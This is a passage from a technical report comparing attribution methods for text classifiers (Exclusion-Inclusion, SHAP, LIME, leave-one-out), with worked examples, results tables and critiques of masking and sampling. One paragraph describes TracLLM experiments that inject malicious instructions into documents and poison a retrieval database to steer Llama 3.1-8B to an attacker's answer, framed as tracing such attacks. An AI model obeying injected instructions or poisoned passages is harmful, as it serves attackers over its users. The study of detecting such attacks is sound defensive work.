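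The researchers inserted the tokens into copies of real texts, set the labels according to the rule and added these examples to the original training data, making it 20% larger. They also put some of the tokens into ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that the model couldn't treat every text with a strange token as a special case. Models trained on this data were at least 99.7% accurate on new texts that followed the rule. Models trained only on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, no better than guessing, so the first group must have learned the rule.

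Precision here is the share of a method's top-ranked tokens that belong to the rule, counting one token for the first rule and two for the others. These are the results for SST-2:

| Method | Model | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | BERT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient length | LSTM | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient × input | BERT | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
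| Gradient × input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | BERT | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | BERT | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| LIME | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent a word. The gradient's length gives a score with no sign, and some researchers had dismissed it for that reason. This score was almost perfect on BERT, but on the LSTM it found only about half of the tokens in the two-token rules. The results of integrated gradients also depended heavily on its settings. The table shows versions that use a mask token (for BERT) or an unknown-word token (for the LSTM) as the blank input.

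LIME is the closest of these methods to SHAP. Like KernelSHAP, it masks random sets of words and fits an additive formula to the model's outputs, but it gives more weight to masked versions that resemble the original text. LIME almost always found a single planted token. On BERT, it missed 12% of the tokens in the token-in-context rule and 23% in the ordered-pair rule. It did worse on longer reviews, missing 23% and 29% on the IMDB collection, whose texts are about ten times as long.

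These figures are for LIME with 3,000 masked versions of each text. With only 100, LIME did considerably worse on long texts, and KernelSHAP might also perform poorly with too few. Bastings and colleagues did not test SHAP, occlusion or EI, so their results are only indirect evidence about EI.

We can work out from the token-in-context rule what EI would do in an ideal case. Suppose a 20-word text has the two special tokens in positions 5 and 15, and the other words have no effect. Masking either token breaks the rule, and masking both has no further effect. EI would therefore give the same score to every run of words that contains at least one of them, which is 140 of the 210 runs. Its single-word scores would identify the two tokens exactly, but most of its phrase scores would be distractions.

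A real model might be harder to explain. Bastings and colleagues inserted the tokens into randomly chosen reviews, so the review's own sentiment matched the planted label in about half of the examples. When the two match, masking a token might barely change the prediction, because the rest of the text supports the same class. They also tried examples in which the planted label always contradicted the original one, and the methods they tested performed about as well as before. Occlusion and EI might not do as well, because they measure a token's effect with the rest of the text in place.

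Finding both tokens doesn't show that they work together. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) tests interaction scores on models trained to classify strings from an artificial grammar perfectly, checking whether the scores match the grammar's rules. Some methods recovered the rules, but only with particular settings.

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) tested large language models on film reviews, with actors' names as the planted clue. They found attention heads (components that pass information between words) that pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. Tracing these early decisions back to the input detected the shortcuts effectively, and switching off the heads reduced the shortcuts' influence. This method needs access to the model's internals, so its success is little evidence about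 how well EI or SHAP would work. But actors' names are usually two words long, so the same reviews would be a good test of whether masking the full name works better than scoring each word separately.

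## When does removing whole phrases mislead?

A removal effect of zero can mean that the model didn't use a phrase, or that other words in the text provided the same information. EI can't distinguish these cases because it masks one run of words at a time and leaves the rest of the text in place. Its other failures come mostly from the filter, the percentage and the search rule that Maji and colleagues added to this step, and most of them are fairly easy to fix.

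### Redundant words

Suppose a long review calls a film "superb" in its first paragraph and "moving" in its last. The model's score is 50 with both words masked and 80 with either or both present. Masking only one word leaves the score at 80, so EI would give each word an effect of 0, although together they add 30 points. When the words are added one at a time, the first adds 30 points and the second adds nothing. Averaging over both orders gives each word a Shapley value of +15.

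Covert and colleagues show why the removal effects miss the 30 points. Fitting an additive formula, as KernelSHAP does, gives the removal effects if the fit uses only the full text and the versions with one part missing. That fit excludes the version with both words missing, which is the only one that scores 50.

In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) make the same point about any two inputs with identical roles when the model needs only one of them. They also claim to prove that leave-one-out scores can't be Shapley values unless an input matters only when everything else is present. This claim is too strong, because leave-one-out scores also equal Shapley values whenever the inputs don't interact.

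Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, measured the problem on the language model Llama 3.1-8B. In one test, they inserted the same malicious instruction five times into long documents. In another, they added five false passages to a database from which the model retrieved text. One copy was generally enough to produce the attacker's answer. Each attribution method then picked the five passages with the highest scores, and these are the shares of its picks that were correct, across three datasets per test:

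| Method | Repeated instruction | False passages |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17–0.21 | 0.24–0.34 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.68–0.79 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.94–0.98 | 0.75–0.87 |

The method in the last row gives the model a single passage and records the probability of the answer. It needs by far the least computation of the three, but it fails when passages affect the answer only in combination. When two planted texts produced the answer together, it found 14% of them in the instruction test and 36% in the false-passage test.

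A sensible check for EI is to run the model twice for each phrase, once with only that phrase masked and once with everything else masked. "Superb" would score 0 in the first run and +30 in the second, which suggests that other words in the text give the model the same information. A phrase with no influence would usually score about zero in both.

The check may change little in texts without repetition. In *Shapley Context Pruning*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to value sets of sentences by how well they answer a question. They built a hard example that gave a drug's new dose in two sentences and named the person who issued it in two others. Leave-one-out scored these four sentences between −0.1 and 0.1, while their Shapley values were between 0.5 and 0.8. But on ordinary benchmarks, the two methods ranked relevant sentences above irrelevant ones almost equally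 often (78.4% and 77.9% of the time in one case), and leave-one-out was usually faster.

Long professional documents repeat facts more often. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, found a second copy of a required fact, such as a figure that appears in several financial statements, for 14 of 26 questions about financial reports. They took questions that four models had answered correctly and masked the official source of the fact. Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the answers stayed correct after this but became wrong once the researchers masked every known copy. These percentages are rough because each model had only 25 to 32 questions.

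Yuan and colleagues distinguish whether a region is necessary from whether the answer depends on the fact. Masking one region tests the first, and masking every copy of the fact tests the second. Neither test can show which copy the model read. Masking the copies that software found closed 78% of the gap between masking only the official source and masking every known copy.

EI could adopt this remedy by masking all copies of a repeated phrase together. In the school essay described earlier, each score for "hand-eye coordination" reflects the effect of masking one mention while the others remain, so the scores don't measure how much the essay gained or lost from the topic.

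*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) argues that an explanation should credit a part of a prompt only for information that the rest doesn't supply. In its example, two people give a walker the same correct directions, and the paper says the credit should go mainly to the first person. But the paper's measure gives exact duplicates a score of zero each, so neither person gets any credit. A score of zero correctly predicts the effect of removing one copy, but it is a poor guide to what the model used.

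### Words far apart

EI masks only unbroken runs of words, so it can't mask a negation and its distant target without also masking everything between them. Suppose that in the review "The film is not, despite its superb cast, any good," the words "not" and "good" have the same effects as in the earlier "not good" review, "superb" always adds 12 points, and the other words have no effect. The full review then scores 47.

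| Words masked | Model's score | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | 82 | −35 |
| "good" | 60 | −13 |
| "not" and "good" only | 62 | −15 |
| the whole run from "not" to "good" | 50 | −3 |

Every run that contains both words also contains "superb", a positive word that cancels most of their effect. EI would give the seven-word run a score of −6.4%, and a reader would conclude that the run barely matters.

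Masking only the two words gives the right figure, −15. Testing every pair this way doesn't take much more computation than EI already does, since a text of n words has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n + 1)/2 runs. To save time, an analyst could test only pairs that include a negating word. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), a survey of the field, describes a common rule that a negation applies to the words after it, up to the next punctuation mark or the end of the sentence. That rule would fail here because the first comma comes straight after "not".

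Contracts contain much larger gaps. *ContractNLI* (2021) is a dataset for testing whether a contract supports a given statement. In 28% of its contract-statement pairs, the evidence is in separate places, sometimes pages apart. In 7% of pairs, an exception in one place reverses a rule in another, and no run of ten words can include both.

### Stopping too early

In the earlier example, EI's faster version splits "not good" and reports only "not". It looks only one word ahead, so it ends the phrase when the next word pushes the prediction in the opposite direction from the words so far. Negated phrases usually contain such a word, so the faster version is least reliable on them, even though they are the best reason to score phrases instead of single words.

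An unimportant word can also cut a phrase short. In "reduced the number of emergency visits", masking "reduced" might lower the score by 2 points and masking "the" might raise it by 0.01. The search would stop at "the", and EI would report "reduced" alone. Adjacent synonyms can leave the search with no direction to follow. If a review says "superb, moving" and either word is enough to produce the same score, masking "superb" doesn't change the score.

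Maji and colleagues reported phrases of up to about ten words, but these lengths may be weak evidence of how long influential phrases are. If each additional word were equally likely to raise or lower the output, a search would reach ten words from one starting point in 512. About ten of the 5,000 starting words would therefore produce runs at least that long by chance.

The simplest remedy is to score every run of up to ten words. For a 5,000-word text, this takes just under 50,000 predictions, compared with about 15,000 for early stopping under the same coin-toss assumption. It would find "not good" but miss negations that span more than ten words.

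Another option is to start with large blocks and narrow them down. Wang and colleagues find the K most influential passages by dividing a text into groups, scoring each group, keeping the K best, splitting those in half and repeating. In the tests with repeated instructions, their full method matched a thorough Shapley estimate in less than a quarter of the time. With phrases, though, the search could separate "not" from "good" or discard a block in which praise and criticism cancel out.

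### Mistakes hidden by the label filter

For regression, EI's first stage masks phrases that make the prediction less accurate, so it can hide the cause of a model's mistake. Suppose a proposal has a true score of 60 and the model predicts 70. Two of its phrases push the prediction up:

| Phrase | Prediction without it | Error without it | Result of stage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "innovative solutions" | 58 | 2 | unimportant, so EI masks it |
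| "statewide network" | 45 | 15 | important, so EI scores it |

The error with both phrases present is 10. "Statewide network" raised the prediction about twice as much as "innovative solutions", but EI keeps it because removing it would push the prediction too far below the true score. Someone investigating why the model overrated this proposal would get a misleading list.

The filter mixes a phrase's effect on accuracy with its effect on the model's output. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) similarly distinguishes occlusion, which explains a model's output, from a method that measures how useful a feature is for training a model. A feature can have a large value under occlusion and a small one under the other method.

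A better design would score every phrase and report its effect on both the prediction and the error. "Innovative solutions" would get +12 points for the prediction and +8 for the error. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) does something close to this for models that forecast quantities such as temperature. The researchers compute Shapley values for the forecast's error, which they note don't explain the forecast itself, and they keep the inputs that made the forecast worse, marked with a negative sign. When they deleted inputs in order of their scores, the signed ranking beat a simpler perturbation method in 24 of 27 runs, compared with 14 for a ranking that ignored the signs.

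### Percentages of small or negative outputs

Because EI scores are percentages of the output, a small output inflates them. A phrase that lowers the output by 3 points scores −150% when the output is 2 and −3.75% when it is 80.

The EI score divides a phrase's effect by the model's output with the phrase included, so its sign reverses when that output is negative. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, suppose a phrase raises the output from −0.6 to −0.4. The phrase made the review more positive, but its EI score is 100 × 0.2 / (−0.4) = −50%, which marks it as harmful. If the same 0.2 increase brought the output to 0.01, the score would be 2,000%, and if it brought the output to 0, the score would be undefined. Adding a constant to the scale would change all these percentages without changing the model.

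For regression, the remedy is to report the effect in points, next to the prediction. For probabilities, a difference in logarithms is a reasonable alternative. If removing a phrase halves a probability, the EI score is +50%, but if removing it doubles the probability, the score is −100%. The log scores are +0.69 and −0.69, so changes by the same ratio get scores of the same size. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a leave-one-out method, AttriBoT, that uses the drop in the log-probability of a model's response.

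Log-odds are even more consistent when there are only two classes, because a phrase changes the log-odds of both classes by the same amount in opposite directions. In the earlier classifier example, EI gave the same phrase +11.1% for "positive" and −100% for "negative", while the changes in log-odds are +0.81 and −0.81.

### Do longer phrases score higher?

Under some measures, a longer phrase can never score lower than a shorter one inside it. One example is conditional mutual information, which Sengupta and colleagues use to measure how much a part of the prompt reduces uncertainty about the output, on average, when the rest of the prompt is already known. By their lemma, a group scores at least as high as any of its members.

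Their proof suggests that the lemma needs an extra assumption, namely that the other members add nothing once one member is known. In fact it always holds. For a group of two parts, A and B, the score splits into two terms:

I(output; A and B | rest) = I(output; A | rest) + I(output; B | rest and A)

The last term is B's own score, because it treats everything except B as known. The other term can't be negative, so the group scores at least as high as B. Reversing the order proves the same for A, and the argument extends to groups of any size.

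Removal effects split in a similar way. For "not good", the first step masks "not" and the second masks "good" as well:

(35 − 70) + (70 − 50) = −35 + 20 = −15

Here the second step has the opposite sign, so the phrase has a smaller effect than "not" alone. Any change in the output counts toward mutual information, whatever its direction, but signed effects can cancel.

If masking a word never raises the output, removal effects grow with phrase length. In a text of pure praise, no phrase can then score higher than the whole text. This may be why the EI paper highlights all of "a fun ride". If so, the highlight is little evidence that the model treats those words as a unit. Reporting the shortest run of words that has most of the effect, such as 90%, would help.

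### Picking the largest effect

The scores at the top of EI's list will tend to exaggerate how much those phrases usually influence the model. Each score accurately measures the effect of one edit, but that effect may combine the phrase's usual influence with a quirk of the edit, such as the model's reaction to the gap left by the mask. A phrase is more likely to rank near the top when the quirk happens to add to its usual influence.

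When there are enough candidate phrases, quirks alone can produce a large score. Suppose no phrase has any real influence, and the quirks are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. The largest of 210 effects would average about 2.8 points, and the largest of 50,000 about 4.2. EI's runs overlap heavily, so their quirks are not independent and the true figures would be lower.

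Because the runs overlap, the list also contains many near-copies. In the earlier example with two planted tokens, 140 of the 210 runs had the same score. An analyst can keep the shortest of the top-scoring runs, remove from the list every run that overlaps it, and repeat with the runs that remain.

To correct the exaggeration, the analyst needs a second, separate measurement. Zhao and colleagues rank inputs using 24 stretches of data and test the ranking on 24 others. With a single review, the analyst can come closest to this by choosing the phrase with one kind of mask and reporting its effect under another, or by testing the same phrase in other reviews. If a phrase's effect falls from 8 points to 3 in the second measurement, 3 is the better estimate of its usual influence.

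## When do word-level SHAP values mislead?

Word-level SHAP values are most likely to mislead someone who uses them to decide what to change in a text. In the "not good" review, "good" has a SHAP value of +3.5, so a writer hoping for a higher score would leave it in. But deleting "good" raises the score by 13 points. The SHAP value is positive because it also averages in the effect of "good" when "not" is absent, which isn't the text the writer is editing.

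### Same values, different edits

Models with identical SHAP values can respond very differently to the same edit. The additive model described earlier adds 3.5 points for "good" and subtracts 18.5 for "not" in every context. Deleting "not" from the review raises that model's score from 35 to 53.5, but the original model's to 70.

The interaction between the two words accounts for the whole difference. Write d for its dividend. If a model scores 50 with both words masked, and the SHAP values are +3.5 and −18.5, then:

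score after deleting "not" = 53.5 − d/2

score after deleting "good" = 31.5 − d/2

The SHAP values place no limit on d, so a third model could have an interaction of the same size as the original's but with the opposite sign:

| Interaction d | Full review | Without "not" | Without "good" | Change from deleting "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −33 (original model) | 35 | 70 | 48 | +13 |
| 0 (additive model) | 35 | 53.5 | 31.5 | −3.5 |
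| +33 | 35 | 37 | 15 | −20 |

Deleting "not" raises the score by 35 points in the first model and by 2 in the third. Deleting "good" raises the score when d is below −7 and lowers it when d is above −7. A writer who has only the SHAP values for the two words can't tell which case applies.

A word can have a negative SHAP value even when deleting it wouldn't change the score. Suppose a model scores a review 90 whenever it contains "masterpiece". Without "masterpiece", the score is 40 if the review contains "slow" and 50 if it doesn't. In a review with both words, the SHAP value of "slow" is the average of −10 and 0, or −5, but deleting "slow" leaves the score at 90.

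*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist for exact Shapley values, so better estimation can't remove them. It counts an input as relevant if the input belongs to some set that guarantees the prediction but would no longer do so if any member were removed. "Masterpiece" guarantees the 90 by itself, so "slow" is irrelevant. The paper shows that an irrelevant input can get a larger Shapley value than a relevant one, and a relevant input can get zero.

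### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved a much more general result that covers every attribution method satisfying the efficiency and linearity axioms, including SHAP and integrated gradients. For such methods, they constructed pairs of models that have the same attribution for an input but behave in opposite ways near it. Anyone who infers the behaviour from the attribution alone must give the same answer for both models, and so will be wrong about one. In the worst case, this inference is no better than random guessing.

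The construction works because SHAP compares the input with a baseline that may be far away, while the user wants to know about small changes to the input. A flexible model can change its behaviour far from the input without changing it nearby, and this can move the attribution to almost any value. The theorem requires a reasonably rich class of models, and neural networks easily meet this condition.

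Even for a model with a single input, a Shapley value doesn't show whether raising the input would raise or lower the output. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) uses the function 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average output is 0 and the output at x = 1 is 2, so the input gets a Shapley value of +2. The function 2x has the same average output, output at x = 1 and Shapley value. But raising x from 1 to 2 lowers the first function's output to 1 and raises the second's to 4.

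An essay scorer could easily behave like the first function. Suppose x is how often an essay uses linking words such as "however". A positive SHAP value might mean that the student uses them more than average and got a higher grade for it. But the student could already be using the best number of them, and adding more would then lower the grade.

Bilodeau's theorems show what can happen but not how often. They also concern numerical inputs that can change slightly, while a word is either present or masked. The closest equivalent for text is the table of three models above. Negation is a practical concern because trained sentiment models have large interactions in phrases such as "never forgot". SHAP values would be a good guide to the effect of deleting words in a text whose words hardly interact.

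Bilodeau and colleagues also consider two other uses of attributions: recourse, which is advice on how to get a better outcome, and finding spurious features, which a model should not rely on. SHAP performed close to chance in some of their experiments. They recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on the inputs needed to answer it. For example, a writer deciding whether to cut "good" would run the model without it. This takes one prediction, fewer than SHAP needs for any useful estimate.

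### Sharing credit

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the values were meant to divide up the total change in output, which is −15 points in the review, and not to predict the effects of edits. This is a valid answer to a question about credit. Removal effects can't give that answer because they don't add up to the total.

Kumar and colleagues accept that Shapley values can explain why the model gave a particular output instead of its average output. They object that the average may be a poor comparison, since perhaps no real input produces it. A fully masked review has a similar problem, because nobody would write one. Chen and Guo avoid this problem in their financial example by comparing the sentence about strong earnings with a neutral sentence that a company could plausibly publish.

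Chen and Guo also defend the axioms as tests of an explanation method. They argue that a method deserves more trust in complicated cases if it gives sensible results where people have clear expectations. Their result about signs is a good example of such a test, but its guarantee doesn't extend to negated words, so success on words like "strong" is weak evidence about "not good".

Kumar and colleagues also object to the linearity axiom. The axiom is natural when a model adds up separate effects, but they see little reason to require it when inputs combine in other ways. Their example is a model that multiplies independent inputs, each of which averages zero. SHAP assigns every input an equal share of the output, however large or small that input is.

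For instance, if the inputs are 10, 1 and 0.1, their product is 1 and each input gets a third of the credit. This equal split is reasonable, because replacing any input with its average of zero would make the product zero. But it doesn't help in choosing which input to increase, since adding 1 to the first input raises the product by only 0.1, while adding 1 to the last raises it by 10.

Kumar and colleagues also argue that people don't explain events by dividing credit. In one of their examples, a beetle's wings grow long at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations, and this beetle has both. People would name the temperature as the cause, because long wings required it but only one of the two mutations. This example conflicts with Shapley values less than they suggest. If the outcome counts as 1 when the temperature and at least one mutation are present, the temperature gets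 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6, so the temperature also ranks first by Shapley value.

The defence is sound for questions about credit, so the dispute is mostly about how readers use the values. Kumar and colleagues cite one study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to judge whether a model was ready to deploy, and another that found no evidence that SHAP helped people assess whether predictions were correct. Bid writers also want to know what to change in their next proposal, and a removal effect suits that question better than a SHAP value.

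### What Shapley residuals measure

A warning beside each SHAP value could show how much the word's effect depends on the other words. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, propose a measure of this dependence. They picture the masked versions of a text as the corners of a cube with one dimension per word. Each edge joins two versions that differ by a single word.

To calculate the residual for "good":

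1. On each edge that adds "good", write down the change in the model's output. Write 0 on every other edge.
2. Find the set of corner scores whose differences along all the edges come closest to these numbers, by least squares.
3. Subtract those differences from the numbers in step 1. What remains is the residual.

A word's Shapley value is the fitted score for the full text minus the fitted score for the fully masked text. If adding the word has the same effect in every context, the fit leaves no residual.

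With two words, the cube is just a square, so the calculation is short:

| Edge | Step 1 | Best fit | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| add "good" to neither | +20 | +11.75 | +8.25 |
| add "good" to "not" | −13 | −4.75 | −8.25 |
| add "not" to neither | 0 | +8.25 | −8.25 |
| add "not" to "good" | 0 | −8.25 | +8.25 |

Following the fit from "neither" to the full text gives 11.75 − 8.25 = +3.5, the SHAP value of "good". The residual's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is 16.5, compared with 0 in the additive model. The two models therefore have the same SHAP values but different residuals.

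*Shapley Residuals* gives two models, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃. Both output 3 when every input is 1. If the inputs are independent with mean zero, each also has a Shapley value of 1 in both models. Yet raising x₂ from 1 to 2 increases the first model's output to 4 and the second's to 5. In the second model, x₂ and x₃ have non-zero residuals, which indicate that the effect of each depends on another input.

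A Shapley value of zero can be even more misleading. In another example from the paper, an invented admissions rule admits only applicants with certain combinations of gender and department. One rejected applicant would have been admitted with a different gender, yet both Shapley values are zero because the main effect and the interaction cancel out.

A milder case of the same cancellation occurred in a model trained on real data to predict whether an office was occupied. For one reading, the light level raised the estimated probability of occupancy by 0.16 when the hour was unknown and lowered it by 0.24 when the hour was known. SHAP averages these effects to −0.04, which makes the light level appear to matter very little.

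Residuals can also help choose phrases. The residual of a phrase is the sum of its words' residuals, and it is zero if the phrase has the same effect whatever the rest of the text contains. In the two-word review, the residuals of "good" and "not" cancel, so a single score is safe for "not good", though not for either word alone.

Computing an exact residual requires running the model on every masked version of the text. The researchers put the practical limit at 20 to 30 inputs, enough for a short review or a proposal divided into about 20 passages. They had not tested whether residuals help people make better decisions.

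A check that takes less computation is to show each word's removal effect next to its SHAP value, which adds only one prediction per word. For "good", a removal effect of −13 next to a SHAP value of +3.5 is an obvious warning. The check can miss interactions that cancel out, but it would catch the simple negations discussed here.

### Models that add up one score per word

Some networks compute a contribution from each part of the input and add these contributions to make the prediction. The contributions therefore explain the prediction exactly, but this design can make the model less accurate. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a network must make errors on certain tasks if each contribution comes from a single input feature.

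Their measure, insertion error, compares the true effect of adding a set of inputs with the sum of the contributions inside that set:

error for S = | true output for S − true output for nothing − sum of contributions in S |

Adding this up over every possible S gives the total error. The proof uses a target made of two products that share some inputs. You et al. call these inputs correlated, but the difficulty comes from multiplying them together, which is an interaction in this report's terms. Their calculated lower bounds on the total error grew roughly exponentially with the number of inputs. Networks that can use groups of inputs avoid the problem, since a target with m products needs at most m groups for zero error.

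These results concern self-explaining networks and don't apply directly to SHAP, which leaves the model unchanged and so can't reduce its accuracy. But the error formula still works for any list of word scores. In the review, the SHAP values leave two gaps of 16.5 points, for a total error of 33. No other pair of word scores has a smaller total, because the errors must add up to at least the size of the interaction. Using the dividends as scores, including one for the pair, brings the total to zero. The error comes from having only one score per word, so a better formula for those scores would not fix it.

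### Different results from the same model

The SHAP values so far have been exact. In practice they are usually estimated from a random sample of masked texts, so a second run on the same model and text can rank the words differently.

Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) measured this on BERT classifiers in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*. They explained 500 restaurant reviews from Yelp and 500 sentence pairs from MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI, five times each with different random seeds. They then calculated the rank correlation between runs and counted how many of the top five tokens each pair of runs shared.

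| Estimate | Yelp: correlation | Yelp: shared top five | Yelp: time per text | MNLI: correlation | MNLI: shared top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 masked texts | 0.16 | 1.1 | 3 seconds | 0.24 | 1.8 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 masked texts | 0.37 | 2.5 | 33 seconds | 0.52 | 3.2 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 masked texts | 0.63 | 3.7 | 123 seconds | 0.76 | 4.1 |
| 25 random orders of unmasking | 0.84 | 3.4 | 184 seconds | 0.75 | 3.5 |

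Researchers have often used 200 masked texts, but at that sample size two runs on a Yelp review typically share only one of their top five tokens. Even with the slowest method, one or two of the five change from run to run. A single top-five list from a small sample therefore largely reflects noise.

Longer texts gave less stable rankings, and stability had already dropped noticeably at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that a few words or short phrases often decide the label, and that a small sample may miss the masked versions that reveal their effect. They also found that two runs can produce similar scores but different rankings. With 25 masked texts per review, the average squared difference between the runs' scores rounded to 0.00, but the rank correlation was 0.04.

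One solution was to train a second BERT model to predict SHAP values directly. Its training data were careful SHAP estimates for thousands of texts, each computed using 25 random orders. The trained model explains a new text in under 50 milliseconds and gives the same answer every time.

Repeatable rankings can still be inaccurate. On Yelp, the trained explainer's rankings had a correlation of 0.61 with the careful estimates, compared with 0.51 for KernelSHAP with 2,000 masked texts. On MNLI, the trained explainer did worse than KernelSHAP, with 0.42 compared with 0.60. Retraining the explainer with a different seed also changed its rankings somewhat, with a correlation of about 0.76 between versions.

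EI and leave-one-out have no such sampling noise. They run the model on a fixed list of masked texts, so their scores don't change between runs if the model is deterministic.

### Different results after retraining

Explanations can also change when the model changes. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, trained 50 models on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts. Each model combined many small decision trees and used word frequencies but not word order. The word with the highest attribution was unstable across the models in 60% of documents, and the top three words were unstable in 91%.

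The other results were more stable than these figures suggest. The average rank correlation between models was 0.905, and only two pairs of words changed order in more than 10% of comparisons. The least stable pair, "eternal" and "hell", changed order in 18.6%. Much of the instability at the top of the ranking may therefore come from near-ties. If two words have values of 5.1 and 5.0, a tiny change in the model can swap them without changing much else.

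Words that tend to appear together are a deeper cause of misleading SHAP values. If "emergency" and "department" almost always occur together in proposals, a model can learn to rely on either word and predict equally well. The random seed used in training may determine which one. SHAP would then rank "emergency" first for one model and "department" first for another, and each ranking would be correct for its model. Scoring "emergency department" as one phrase should remove most of this variation, because the phrase's combined effect stays about the same across models.

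Caraker and colleagues prove that when models disagree about the order of some pair of inputs, no ranking can match each model, stay the same across models and order every pair. If one model puts A above B and another puts B above A, no fixed order can agree with both. They acknowledge that SHAP correctly computes Shapley values for each model, so this isn't a criticism of SHAP. On a medical dataset, two other ways of ranking inputs were even less stable than SHAP.

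They also separated the two sources of variation on data with 30 numerical inputs, which form 435 pairs. When KernelSHAP explained one network repeatedly, 11% of the pairs had an unstable order, and using more replacement values reduced this to 4%. Across 20 separately trained networks, 87% of the pairs were unstable. Retraining mattered more there, but this could be different for text, which has far more inputs and makes small samples much noisier. Running SHAP several times on one model before comparing it with a retrained model would show how much of the variation is noise.

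Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the sizes of the SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties where the models disagree. This is sensible for someone studying which words generally predict a score. But a company whose proposal will be scored by one particular model needs that model's values, even if retraining would change them.

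## How does the way of masking change the answer?

A comma can get a sizeable attribution score because of what the method puts in its place. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun", and its probability for the positive class was 0.979. Replacing the second comma with padding lowered the probability to 0.890. EI uses the same kind of mask, so it would give the comma a score of +9.1%. Replacing the comma with the word "a" gave a probability of 0.977, so the model was probably reacting to the padding rather than the loss of the comma.

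Removing a phrase from a review usually leaves a text that differs in kind from those the model learned from, which makes it an out-of-distribution input. The measured effect then combines the loss of the phrase's meaning with the model's reaction to a damaged text. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) describes a hypothetical classifier that labels every ungrammatical sentence negative. It correctly labels "It's a masterpiece" positive, but removing almost any word breaks the grammar and flips the label, so almost every word seems important. In a negative review, breaking the grammar leaves the label unchanged, so no word seems important.

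### How much of the text disappears

EI usually leaves most of the text intact. In a 5,000-word proposal, its early-stopping search masks about ten words at a time, or 0.2% of the text. Scoring every run in a 20-word review masks a larger share, but about three-quarters of the runs still leave at least half of the review unmasked. The exception is regression with a known true score, because the words that stage 1 masks stay masked during stage 2. If stage 1 masks 12 of the 20 words, EI computes every score on a text that is mostly zeros.

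SHAP relies far more on heavily masked texts than Exclusion-Inclusion does. In a 20-word review, half of the weight in each word's Shapley value falls on versions with at least ten of the other 19 words masked. Every SHAP calculation also depends on the fully masked text, the least natural version. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) found that models fine-tuned only on ordinary text did worse on fully masked inputs than a rule that always picks the most common class. A model with no information should be able to match that rule, so the shortfall suggests that the masks themselves affected the predictions.

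One bad output can change the scores substantially. In the "not good" review, suppose a different mask makes the model output 30 instead of 50 when both words are missing, and the other three outputs stay the same. The SHAP value of "good" rises from +3.5 to +13.5, and that of "not" rises from −18.5 to −8.5. EI's scores for the single words don't change, but the removal effect of "not good" goes from −15 to +5. EI is therefore safer than SHAP only when the masked part is small.

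### What each mask measures

| What replaces the phrase | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Zeros or padding (EI) | the effect of putting blank positions there |
| Nothing (deletion) | the effect of cutting the phrase |
| A mask token | the effect of hiding which words are there, if the model has learned to read the token that way |
| Neutral text | the effect of writing that text instead |
| Words sampled from a language model | how the phrase compares with what writers usually put there |

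Maji and colleagues justify the zeros by analogy with padding, which appears in a network's training inputs. But padding normally sits at one end of a text, so a block of zeros in the middle of a sentence is unlike those inputs.

Deletion matches an edit a writer could make. If a bid writer is deciding whether to cut a sentence, the model's output for the shorter text is part of what they need to know, even if the cut leaves bad grammar.

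Kim and colleagues' method, input marginalisation, replaces a word with every likely alternative and averages the results:

output without word i = Σ p(w given the rest of the text) × output with w in place of word i

BERT supplies the probabilities. Its vocabulary has more than 30,000 tokens, so the method skips any with a probability below 0.00001. For a phrase, it averages over combinations of words, and the computation needed grows quickly.

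On 500 film-review sentences, words that human annotators marked as neutral scored an average of 0.053 with this method and 0.175 with padding. This is the most direct evidence that EI's mask inflates the scores of unimportant words. Some of the gap may instead arise because BERT often predicts the original word or a similar one, which shrinks the score. Sampling and occlusion still pads the phrase itself, so Kim and colleagues argue that it has the same problem as EI.

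When a method replaces a word with sampled words, their meanings affect the score. Harbecke and Alt used a similar method on a review that calls a film "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". The replacements for "forced" included "warm" and "wonderful", either of which made RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, classify the review as positive. The method therefore gave "forced" a high score. Deletion did not, because "familiar and thoroughly condescending" is negative enough without it. Both scores are reasonable, but a writer who wants to know the effect of removing "forced" needs the deletion score.

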